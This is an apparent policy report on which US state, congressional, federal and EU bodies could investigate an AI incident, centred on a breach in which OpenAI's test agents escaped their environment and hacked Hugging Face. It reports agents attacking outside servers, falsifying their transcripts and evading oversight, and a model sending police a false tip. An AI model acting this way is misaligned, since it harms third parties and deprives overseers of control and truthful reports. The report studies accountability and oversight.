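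Alabama, a member of that group, then issued its own subpoena to investigate whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The state wants all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, August 24, 2026). Like the FTC, Attorney General Steve Marshall faces the difficulty of tying the breach to a misled consumer.

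California has gone further. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. The subpoena covered the breach and other cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that its failure to secure and monitor its tests created a public nuisance and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

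A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as health or safety. The theory suits an AI incident because the state does not have to prove that a customer was deceived, and it applies as easily to an unreleased model as to a product. Courts disagree about how broadly the theory applies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance verdict against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company did not interfere with any right of the general public. Bonta will presumably answer that the tests themselves are the danger.

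The lawsuit may also give California a way to get the model involved in the attack rerun under supervision, which no federal agency clearly has. California's court rules allow the same kind of inspection as the federal rules, so Bonta's lawyers could ask the judge to order the rerun. OpenAI would object that this is dangerous and expensive, and the judge might limit it or refuse. Still, it is probably the best existing legal route to the experiment that METR and Redwood could not do. A settlement could end the case before anyone performs it.

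Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The court-ordered changes would matter far more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

The largest group of state cases instead concerns ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over these effects on October 14. Each state filed in its own court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), although news reports often describe a single multistate suit. Reports that count nine states probably include Florida, which had sued in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight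 US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

The eight states' complaints accuse OpenAI of telling families that ChatGPT was safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm. They are unlikely to reveal much about how hacking agents escaped a test. Arkansas's complaint comes closest to that subject, because the state also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

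### Could a state analyze the evidence?

No attorney general's office is publicly known to have a team that can analyze a frontier model's behavior. States often make up for small staffs by hiring outsiders. At least six states have used outside law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. Those firms can pay expert witnesses, but the experts will be hard to find for the same reasons federal agencies struggle to recruit them. California's Office of Emergency Services has at least one employee who knows the field, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report before he joined.

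The amount of evidence is a more serious problem. By the end of September, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for other incidents. It was using some 7,000 specialized chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expected the search to take months, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would last less than three weeks. A state investigating one incident would need only a small part of the data. But to check OpenAI's claim to have found all the serious incidents, the state would have to rely on the company's search or persuade a court to make the company pay for another.

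Arnold and Llerena think states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security, and expect the federal government to take the lead on these threats. They also criticize state laws that stop agencies from passing on what developers tell them about internal use. SB 53 is better on incidents because it lets California send incident reports to the federal government.

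### Can Washington stop the states?

The Trump administration has tried several times to block state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to convince a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law.

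SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more vulnerable to such challenges than the main tools of the attorneys general, because they are written specifically for AI. Alabama's deceptive practices law applies to car dealers as well as to OpenAI, and a federal court would have little reason to strike it down. If the department defeated SB 53 entirely, California would lose its incident reports but could probably continue its lawsuit. Congress could take more power from the states, and some pending bills would limit state AI laws. Such limits would now annoy Republicans as well as Democrats. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach, a Republican, said of federal legislation that the states were "not going to hold our breath", according to The Free Press Journal.

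### What a congressional committee can demand

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and sworn testimony from almost anyone. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that this power is part of making laws, so an inquiry must have a valid legislative purpose and concern a subject on which Congress could legislate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court added that Congress may not expose people merely for the sake of exposure. An inquiry into AI incidents would easily meet these requirements, since members have already introduced bills on the subject. OpenAI would have a stronger objection if a committee announced that it wanted to prove the company guilty of a crime.

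Congress may also be able to see material that other investigators cannot. Committees have long claimed they can decide whether to respect attorney-client privilege, which might otherwise protect the notes CrowdStrike made for OpenAI's lawyers. The Supreme Court suggested in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that witnesses keep this privilege before Congress, so OpenAI would have a reason to resist.

Enforcing a congressional subpoena is slow. If a witness defies one, the full House or Senate can vote to refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute for criminal contempt. A conviction carries up to a year in jail. The Senate can instead ask a federal court to order compliance, as it did with Backpage, a classified advertising website that a Senate subcommittee was investigating over sex trafficking. The subcommittee issued its subpoena in October 2015, the Senate voted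 96 to 0 to enforce it in March 2016, and a judge ordered the company to comply that August. The subcommittee published its report in January 2017, 15 months after the subpoena. Frontier AI developers would release several new models during a delay that long.

Who can use these powers depends on which party controls Congress. A letter from a single member has no legal force, and Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A subpoena normally needs the support of the committee's chair or a majority of its members. Democrats will hold the chairs and the committee majorities after they take control of Congress in January. Any House subpoena issued before then expires with the current Congress.

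Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. After he loses the chair in January, he will need Democratic votes to compel anything. Those votes may not be hard to get, since members of both parties have criticized the company. But an investigation that depends on election results is less reliable than one that a statute requires.

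In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a Brennan Center brief from late September, Toh (2026) argues that the government must evaluate systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation. This advice is sensible and fits the legal limits on Congress. A committee that compared how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta isolate and monitor their tests would learn more about what a law should require than one that spent a year on OpenAI's mistakes, and it would have a clearer legislative purpose.

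### What the 737 MAX inquiry achieved

The House Transportation Committee's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good example of what Congress can do. It began in March 2019, after the plane's second fatal crash, and ended with a report of more than 230 pages in September 2020. In those 18 months the committee held five hearings, collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others, and interviewed about two dozen Boeing and FAA employees.

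The committee found out who had known what. It learned, for example, that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's new flight control software activated unexpectedly, and that he described the result as catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within four seconds and did not tell the FAA about the test. The committee also reported that there was pressure to cut costs and that the FAA had left too much safety checking to Boeing's staff. Three months after the committee's report, Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification. A similar inquiry could explain how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings before the breach.

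But the committee could concentrate on the company's conduct because others had worked out why the planes crashed. Indonesian investigators, with help from the National Transportation Safety Board, published their final report on the first crash in October 2019, and aviation authorities from several countries had reviewed how the FAA certified the flight controls. For the Hugging Face breach, the nearest equivalent is METR and Redwood's six-day inquiry, which did not examine how training produced the agents' behavior. A committee would have to find someone to examine that, or accept OpenAI's explanation.

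### Who would advise Congress?

Congress once had its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972. The office wrote about 750 studies for lawmakers on subjects from acid rain to computer security. It cost a little over $20 million a year when the new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink the government. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again. The law also lets the office's governing board, made up of members of Congress, issue subpoenas. But the office studied technologies rather than incidents, and rebuilding its staff would take years.

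The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has taken over some of this work. It formed a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown to more than 100 people, and it can lend staff to committees. Its legal powers are mainly over the government, so it could demand CAISI's records and report on whether federal agencies had responded well to the breach. It can generally see a private company's records only where a statute or contract gives it access. Its specialists cover fields from nuclear waste to medicine, and few are likely to have trained or tested a frontier model.

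### The two routes against the six requirements

The powers of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, come close to disproving the mandate part of Arnold and Llerena's claim. SB 53 covers a large developer's safety practices, including its internal use of models, and Bonta can subpoena the evidence. His office has not shown that it can establish the technical facts. Congress is not an agency, so even a successful committee inquiry would not disprove the claim, though it might make a new agency seem less urgent.

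| Requirement | States | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Met in California, where SB 53 covers safety practices and internal use; partly met where a state must rely on consumer protection law | Met: any subject on which Congress could legislate |
| Notice of incidents | Partly met: developers must report, but the definition excludes most incidents without deaths or injuries | Not met: committees rely on the press, whistleblowers and the developers |
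| Preservation of evidence | Partly met: the duty usually begins when a company expects an inquiry or a lawsuit | Partly met: destroying records to obstruct an inquiry is a crime, but developers have no standing duty to keep them |
| Compulsory process | Met: attorneys general can compel documents and testimony | Met: committees can too, though enforcement may take a year or more |
| Expert access | Partly met: a court may let a state's experts test a model during a lawsuit, but no state is known to have its own specialists | Partly met: committees can subpoena logs and borrow GAO staff, but have no clear right to run a model |
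| Published findings | Partly met: anonymized yearly summaries in California, and whatever comes out in court | Partly met: committees may publish almost anything, but need not |

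## How do bodies that have both legal powers and technical staff work?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and road vehicles. It can compel evidence and employs engineers who can interpret it. Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena want an AI investigator modeled on the NTSB. The board opened in 1967, and a 1974 law separated it from the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it often has to criticize. The president appoints and the Senate confirms its five members, who vote on its findings. In 2024 it had roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $140 million, 14 times what CAISI receives.

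### From the accident to the subpoena

The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident, but it chooses which highway crashes to examine. For railroads and pipelines, the U.S. Code requires an investigation when an accident meets a threshold such as a death or substantial property damage. The board may also investigate other transportation accidents that are catastrophic or involve "problems of a recurring character".

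Congress left it to the NTSB to write the reporting rules for aircraft. Under those rules, an operator must notify the board immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, recordings and records until the board takes custody or releases them. Until then, the operator may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage. Anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft commits a crime.

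The National Transportation Safety Board can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence. Its investigators can enter the accident site, inspect related records and factories, and test the aircraft and its parts. The board alone decides which tests to run, who performs them and who may watch. An AI investigator with the same authority could choose which experiments to run when a developer reruns a model.

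Except in marine cases, an NTSB investigation takes priority over other federal investigations, although the other agencies keep their powers. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs that someone caused the accident on purpose, the FBI takes the lead and the NTSB may continue its work. Congress added this rule in 2000, after the two agencies clashed over TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996. The FBI spent 16 months looking for evidence of a bomb or missile. The NTSB concluded after four years that a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. An AI investigator would need a similar rule, because a break-in by an AI agent can look like a crime at first, as one did to Hugging Face.

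### The missing bolts at Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. A month later the NTSB reported that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing before the flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back.

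The investigators then had to find out how this mistake could happen in a factory without anyone noticing. Boeing had no record of the work. In March the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not named the 25 people on the team responsible for doors, and the company supplied the names soon afterward. Boeing kept factory security video for only 30 days, so the footage of the repair no longer existed. In June 2025 the board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA, which regulates Boeing.

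Arnold and Llerena want something very close to this for AI. The NTSB established the main technical fact within weeks, then spent about 16 more months investigating the company's conduct. Anyone investigating the Hugging Face breach would have to do the same kind of work to explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7.

Even the NTSB lost evidence when it investigated the 2024 Alaska Airlines door plug blowout, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over the blowout before anyone switched it off. Congress responded with a 2024 law requiring airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours. The case supports GovAI's advice to specify in advance which data AI developers must keep.

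### Borrowing the manufacturer's engineers

The NTSB cannot employ a specialist in every engine and flight computer. It therefore invites organizations whose employees or products were involved in an accident to become "parties" to the investigation and send technical experts. After an airliner crash, the parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA always takes part. The experts work in groups on subjects such as engines or maintenance records, and an NTSB investigator leads each group.

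Companies that take part in a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation may not send lawyers or people who handle insurance claims, and they may not release information from the investigation without permission. They can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its five board members decide the probable cause.

One objection to this system is that a company facing large damages claims helps to collect the evidence against it. RAND researchers who reviewed the system in the late 1990s warned about this conflict of interest and urged the board to use more independent experts. The NTSB tries to manage the conflict by controlling what the parties see. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published comments on the crash. In June 2024 it stopped sharing evidence with Boeing in the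 missing bolts case because a Boeing executive had given reporters unreleased details. Both companies still had to answer the board's demands for evidence.

The party system therefore depends on the subpoena. METR and Redwood also relied on OpenAI's staff and data, but the company could have withdrawn its cooperation, and it controlled which non-public information they published.

An agency with subpoena power can still depend on the company it is investigating. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB needed Tesla's software to read much of the car's data. Investigators examining an AI developer could similarly depend on its internal tools, and they would want someone outside the company to check what the tools produced.

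### What happens to the findings

The NTSB must publish a report on every accident it investigates and make it available free online. If a report is still unfinished two years after the accident, the board must explain the delay to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days.

A federal statute, published on GovInfo, bars anyone from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report in a civil suit for damages. Companies can therefore help explain an accident without worrying that the board's conclusion will decide a lawsuit. The board's regulations, published by the Government Publishing Office, define its investigators' factual reports separately from board reports, and plaintiffs often try to use the facts. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge excluded both an NTSB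 report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. Victims can still sue, but they must prove the cause of the accident with other evidence. The statute does not protect companies from prosecutors.

The NTSB has no power to fine a company, ground an aircraft or write safety standards. It can only make recommendations, although the transportation secretary must respond to those addressed to the department. Its lack of enforcement power makes it easier for companies to cooperate and leaves the board free to criticize regulators. But others may ignore its recommendations for a long time. After a 1969 train collision in Connecticut, the board recommended systems that stop trains automatically. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people.

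When a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. No federal agency has comparable authority to halt an AI developer's tests. Even an excellent report from an AI investigator could go only to the developers, Congress and the states.

### Chemical plants and collapsed buildings

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) has similar powers but only about a tenth of the NTSB's budget. Congress created it in 1990 to investigate accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or cause substantial property damage. It can enter plants and subpoena evidence, but it cannot punish anyone. In its best-known investigation, the board traced the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, to an overfilled tower and, behind that, to years of cost cutting by BP's managers. The case shows that even a small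 agency can investigate both a technical failure and the decisions that led to it.

The board's history also shows that an agency may be slow to use the powers Congress grants it. The 1990 law required the board to write a rule making companies report accidents, but the board did not do so until 2020, after a federal judge ordered it to.

In another case, Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, resisted the board's subpoenas after the rig's 2010 explosion, arguing that the accident was outside the board's jurisdiction. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the board published its final report in 2016. Developers would probably have even more room to dispute what counts as an AI incident, because the term is so new.

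CAISI's parent agency, NIST, can issue subpoenas when it investigates building failures because the engineers who first studied the World Trade Center's collapse had no legal power to demand evidence. They waited months for the building plans, while contractors sent much of the steel away as scrap. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act, NIST's director should send a team within 48 hours of a failure if possible. The team, made up of NIST staff and outside specialists, looks for the likely technical cause and recommends changes to building codes, which state and local governments may adopt or reject.

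NIST has combined voluntary standards work with compulsory investigations for more than 20 years without becoming a regulator. That weakens the argument that CAISI could not hold such powers, although CAISI tests secret products that developers give it, and NIST has no such arrangement with building owners. Congress would also have to broaden what NIST can investigate, since its teams study why structures fail and do not assign fault. The work can be slow. Champlain Towers South, a Florida apartment building, collapsed in June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST began investigating within days but had not published its final report by the end of 2025.

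### A review board that could only ask

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest the United States has come to an NTSB for computer incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with 15 members from government and private companies. The members had other full-time jobs, and the board could not issue subpoenas.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's first report, in July 2022, was about Log4j, a free program for recording computer activity that developers had built into a huge number of products. A flaw in it let attackers take over servers. The board gathered information from about 80 organizations and warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. Relying on voluntary cooperation worked fairly well here because the board was mostly studying how the whole industry had responded.

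In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board published a report on an intrusion in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had left a public statement about the probable cause uncorrected for months after realizing it was inaccurate.

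The Microsoft report is good evidence that a body without subpoena power can criticize a powerful company's conduct. But Microsoft chose to cooperate, and the board never learned how the hackers had obtained the key, because Microsoft didn't know and the board could not search the company's systems. The board also had a potential conflict of interest because its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft. She did not take part in the review.

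In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. They never finished the inquiry. Since no statute had created the board, the department could end its work with a memo.

### Europe's powers over the same developers

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority over developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

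The office can demand documents and information. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself, including by accessing source code, and can appoint independent experts to help. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. In 2026 the office made requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

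This comes closer to expert access than anything the US agencies have. The Commission has said that the whole office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other tasks, such as promoting AI research and industry in Europe. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the office had no authority over the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though it would struggle to argue this about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

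| Body | What can open an inquiry | How it gets evidence | Must it publish an account of the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Any civil aircraft accident; other accidents by severity or choice | Subpoenas, entry and control over tests | Yes |
| CSB | A chemical release that causes death, serious injury or major damage | Subpoenas and entry | Yes |
| NIST's building teams | A building failure that killed many people or could have | Subpoenas and entry | Yes |
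| Cyber Safety Review Board | A major cyber incident that officials selected | Voluntary cooperation | No |
| EU AI Office | Doubts about compliance, or a serious risk from a model | Binding requests and model access, with fines for refusal | No |

### What would carry over to AI?

AI investigators would have a large advantage over crash investigators, who cannot repeat a crash with the same aircraft. If the developer has kept the model and the test environment, AI investigators can repeat the run and change one condition at a time. For example, they could assign tasks that the agents can complete and see whether the attacks stop.

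A single rerun would prove little, because a model's choices vary from run to run. Suppose an agent attacks an outside server in 5% of runs. The chance of seeing no attack in *n* independent runs is 0.95 to the power *n*, so investigators need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Hugging Face breach involved about 1,200 agents that influenced each other, so each run would have to repeat the whole test. Because this would be expensive, investigators might have to settle for smaller experiments that leave some doubt about the cause.

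Judging the developer's precautions would be harder than judging an aircraft manufacturer's. The NTSB can check a missing bolt against an approved design and a maintenance manual. AI developers have no agreed engineering standard for how well to seal a test environment, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. Investigators could still explain how the agents got out, but their judgment of whether the barriers were good enough would be partly opinion. This is a reason for caution about blame in early reports, but a weak one for delaying investigations, because their findings are among the best material for writing standards.

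Slowness would be a serious problem, as it is for congressional committees, because NTSB investigations commonly take one to two years. Preliminary reports could partly solve this. In the missing bolts case, the NTSB published one after a month and the full explanation later. An early account of how the agents escaped would help other developers check their own barriers, even if nobody yet knew what in the training had made the agents attack.

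Having to investigate every AI incident would overwhelm a small agency, since METR alone documented 44 in one survey. But if the agency could investigate only incidents that caused deaths or injuries, it would have to leave out the Hugging Face breach. The NTSB's discretion to take up recurring problems would suit AI better, if developers had to report enough incidents for the investigator to see a pattern.

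Independent expertise is the hardest part of the model to copy, because independent AI experts are scarce. The NTSB's statute allows special boards of inquiry for air accidents, whose outside members must have relevant training and no financial interest in an aviation company involved (FedLexGraph, *CHAPTER 11*, an unofficial copy). A similar rule for AI would exclude many of the best-qualified people, because they own shares in developers. An AI investigator could use the developer's engineers, as the NTSB does under its party rules, but it would need enough specialists of its own to notice when those engineers were wrong or evasive. CAISI's team would be a good start, but it is probably too small to do this work alongside its testing.

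### Can the president fire the investigators?

Congress tried to protect the NTSB's members by letting the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 the White House fired Alvin Brown, a Biden appointee, in a short email that gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reports that the Senate confirmed Brown's replacement, the American Airlines executive John DeLeeuw, by 50 votes to 45 in February 2026. Trump removed a second member, Todd Inman, in March.

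On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to fire FTC commissioners. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar agencies at will. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history.

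Brown's lawsuit tested whether the ruling also applies to a body that mainly investigates. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed it on October 31. She accepted that Trump had violated the statute but held that the restriction could not override the Constitution, according to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). She counted accident investigation among the board's executive functions, along with helping law enforcement and issuing binding regulations. A higher court could disagree, but for now Congress should assume that a president could fire the leaders of any new AI investigator with subpoena power.

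It is less certain whether this would corrupt the findings. In January 2026, eight months after Brown's removal, the NTSB blamed failures at the FAA for a collision near Washington that killed 67 people, so the board was still willing to criticize the government. An AI investigator might come under more pressure, because the White House has had public disputes with Anthropic and works closely with several of its competitors.

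Firing members can also stop an agency from acting, without changing any of its findings. The NTSB needs three members to exercise its powers. According to *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026), Michael Graham announced that he would retire on October 2, which would leave the board with three members unless someone filled a seat first. Removing one more member would then leave the board unable to act.

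The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit presidential influence through procedural rules, such as requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. These rules make it harder for one party to control an agency, but they also make it easier to block an unwelcome report. A duty to publish would be more useful to an AI investigator. The NTSB usually releases its factual evidence before its members vote on the cause, and Congress could require this for AI incidents. If a president then replaced the members, the public could still check the new members' conclusions against the published evidence.

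## Which proposals would create or empower an investigator, and how do they differ?

Senator Edward Markey's bill to create a board of investigations comes closest to what Arnold and Llerena want. Bills from other members of Congress would set up a review board inside an existing agency, have models tested before release, or have the Commerce Department license private assessors. None of these bills had passed either house by early December 2026, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3.

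### Boards that would investigate incidents

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could subpoena witnesses but could not regulate anyone. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations, and that it would investigate organizational as well as technical causes. Arnold and Llerena say no agency can investigate both kinds of cause.

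The board would investigate major cyber incidents on civilian federal systems and on other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. It would also study near misses and failures by regulators. Its mandate would cover most break-ins by AI agents, but some AI incidents are not cyber incidents. For example, Anthropic's model sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip through a public web form.

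Neither outlet mentions a budget or special pay rules for the board. Without them, the board would probably have as much trouble hiring AI specialists as CAISI does.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R-TX) and Ritchie Torres (D-NY), would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. The board would look for the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Its members would decide by majority vote whether to open each investigation, using published criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Infosecurity Magazine mentions rules on the board's access to information, but neither article mentions a subpoena power. Without one, the board would depend on companies' cooperation, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

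In May 2025 several senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to restore that earlier board, whose members it had dismissed, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). The ROOT CAUSE Act would establish a similar body by statute, so the department could no longer abolish it with a memo. But the board would still be part of a department whose head answers to the president.

Luttrell's board could draw on experts recruited under a companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act. The bill would start a pilot program to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and private companies into CISA.

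### Testing models before release

Several senators would rather have the government examine models before release. In July, Senator Mark Warner published the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $100,000 a day if it did not correct the violation within seven days.

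Warner's bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, with members from NIST, the Commerce and Treasury departments, CISA and the NSA, and outside experts. The board would write best practices and work out how to test for dangerous abilities, but it would not investigate incidents. Companies could report incidents to NIST voluntarily.

Warner and two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill combines a safety board with 45 days of access before release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on September 29.

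An older bipartisan bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the testing to the Energy Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The department would have 90 days to set up a mandatory testing program, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers and long experience of guarding nuclear weapons secrets, so they could probably store and run a dangerous model more safely than most agencies. The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction.

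Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a new department instead. A department could have its own budget and career staff, but setting one up is slow and disruptive. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and two decades later the Government Accountability Office still listed parts of its management as high-risk.

A duty that begins shortly before a model's release would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and neither would the voluntary framework in Trump's June order.

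### Commerce and licensed private assessors

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a 74-page House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The definition resembles California's, but California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. The bill does not define "loss of control." A late report could cost a developer up to $1 million for each day of delay.

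The bill divides developers by size. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private assessor. At least every six months, the assessor would judge whether the company was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models it used only internally. The assessor could demand records and access to systems and staff, and a developer that refused would face the same daily fines.

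The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time after a critical safety incident. Private assessors would carry out this assessment, which is the closest the bill comes to an investigation. The under secretary could not subpoena documents or question witnesses under oath. Officials could ask for an assessor's full report and the material behind it. Refusing such a request is not on the list of violations that lead to fines, so the attorney general would have to ask a court to order compliance.

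The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's SB 53. An emergency order would last up to 45 days at first, and a final order could follow for renewable 90-day periods. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. That would rule out the kind of informal pressure that led Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models.

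The bill grew out of a longer draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FRONTIER Act includes no such funding, and the fee it would charge large developers would cover only the cost of registering them. The under secretary might therefore have trouble hiring enough specialists to check the assessors' work.

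Two narrower bills deal mainly with reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to tell Commerce about dangerous events within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. These events include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, which could well cover the agents that falsified their transcripts. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran also sponsors, would allow 15 days for reports, and a company could face a penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, Broadband Breakfast reports. Both bills would help an investigator learn of incidents, but neither is known to create one.

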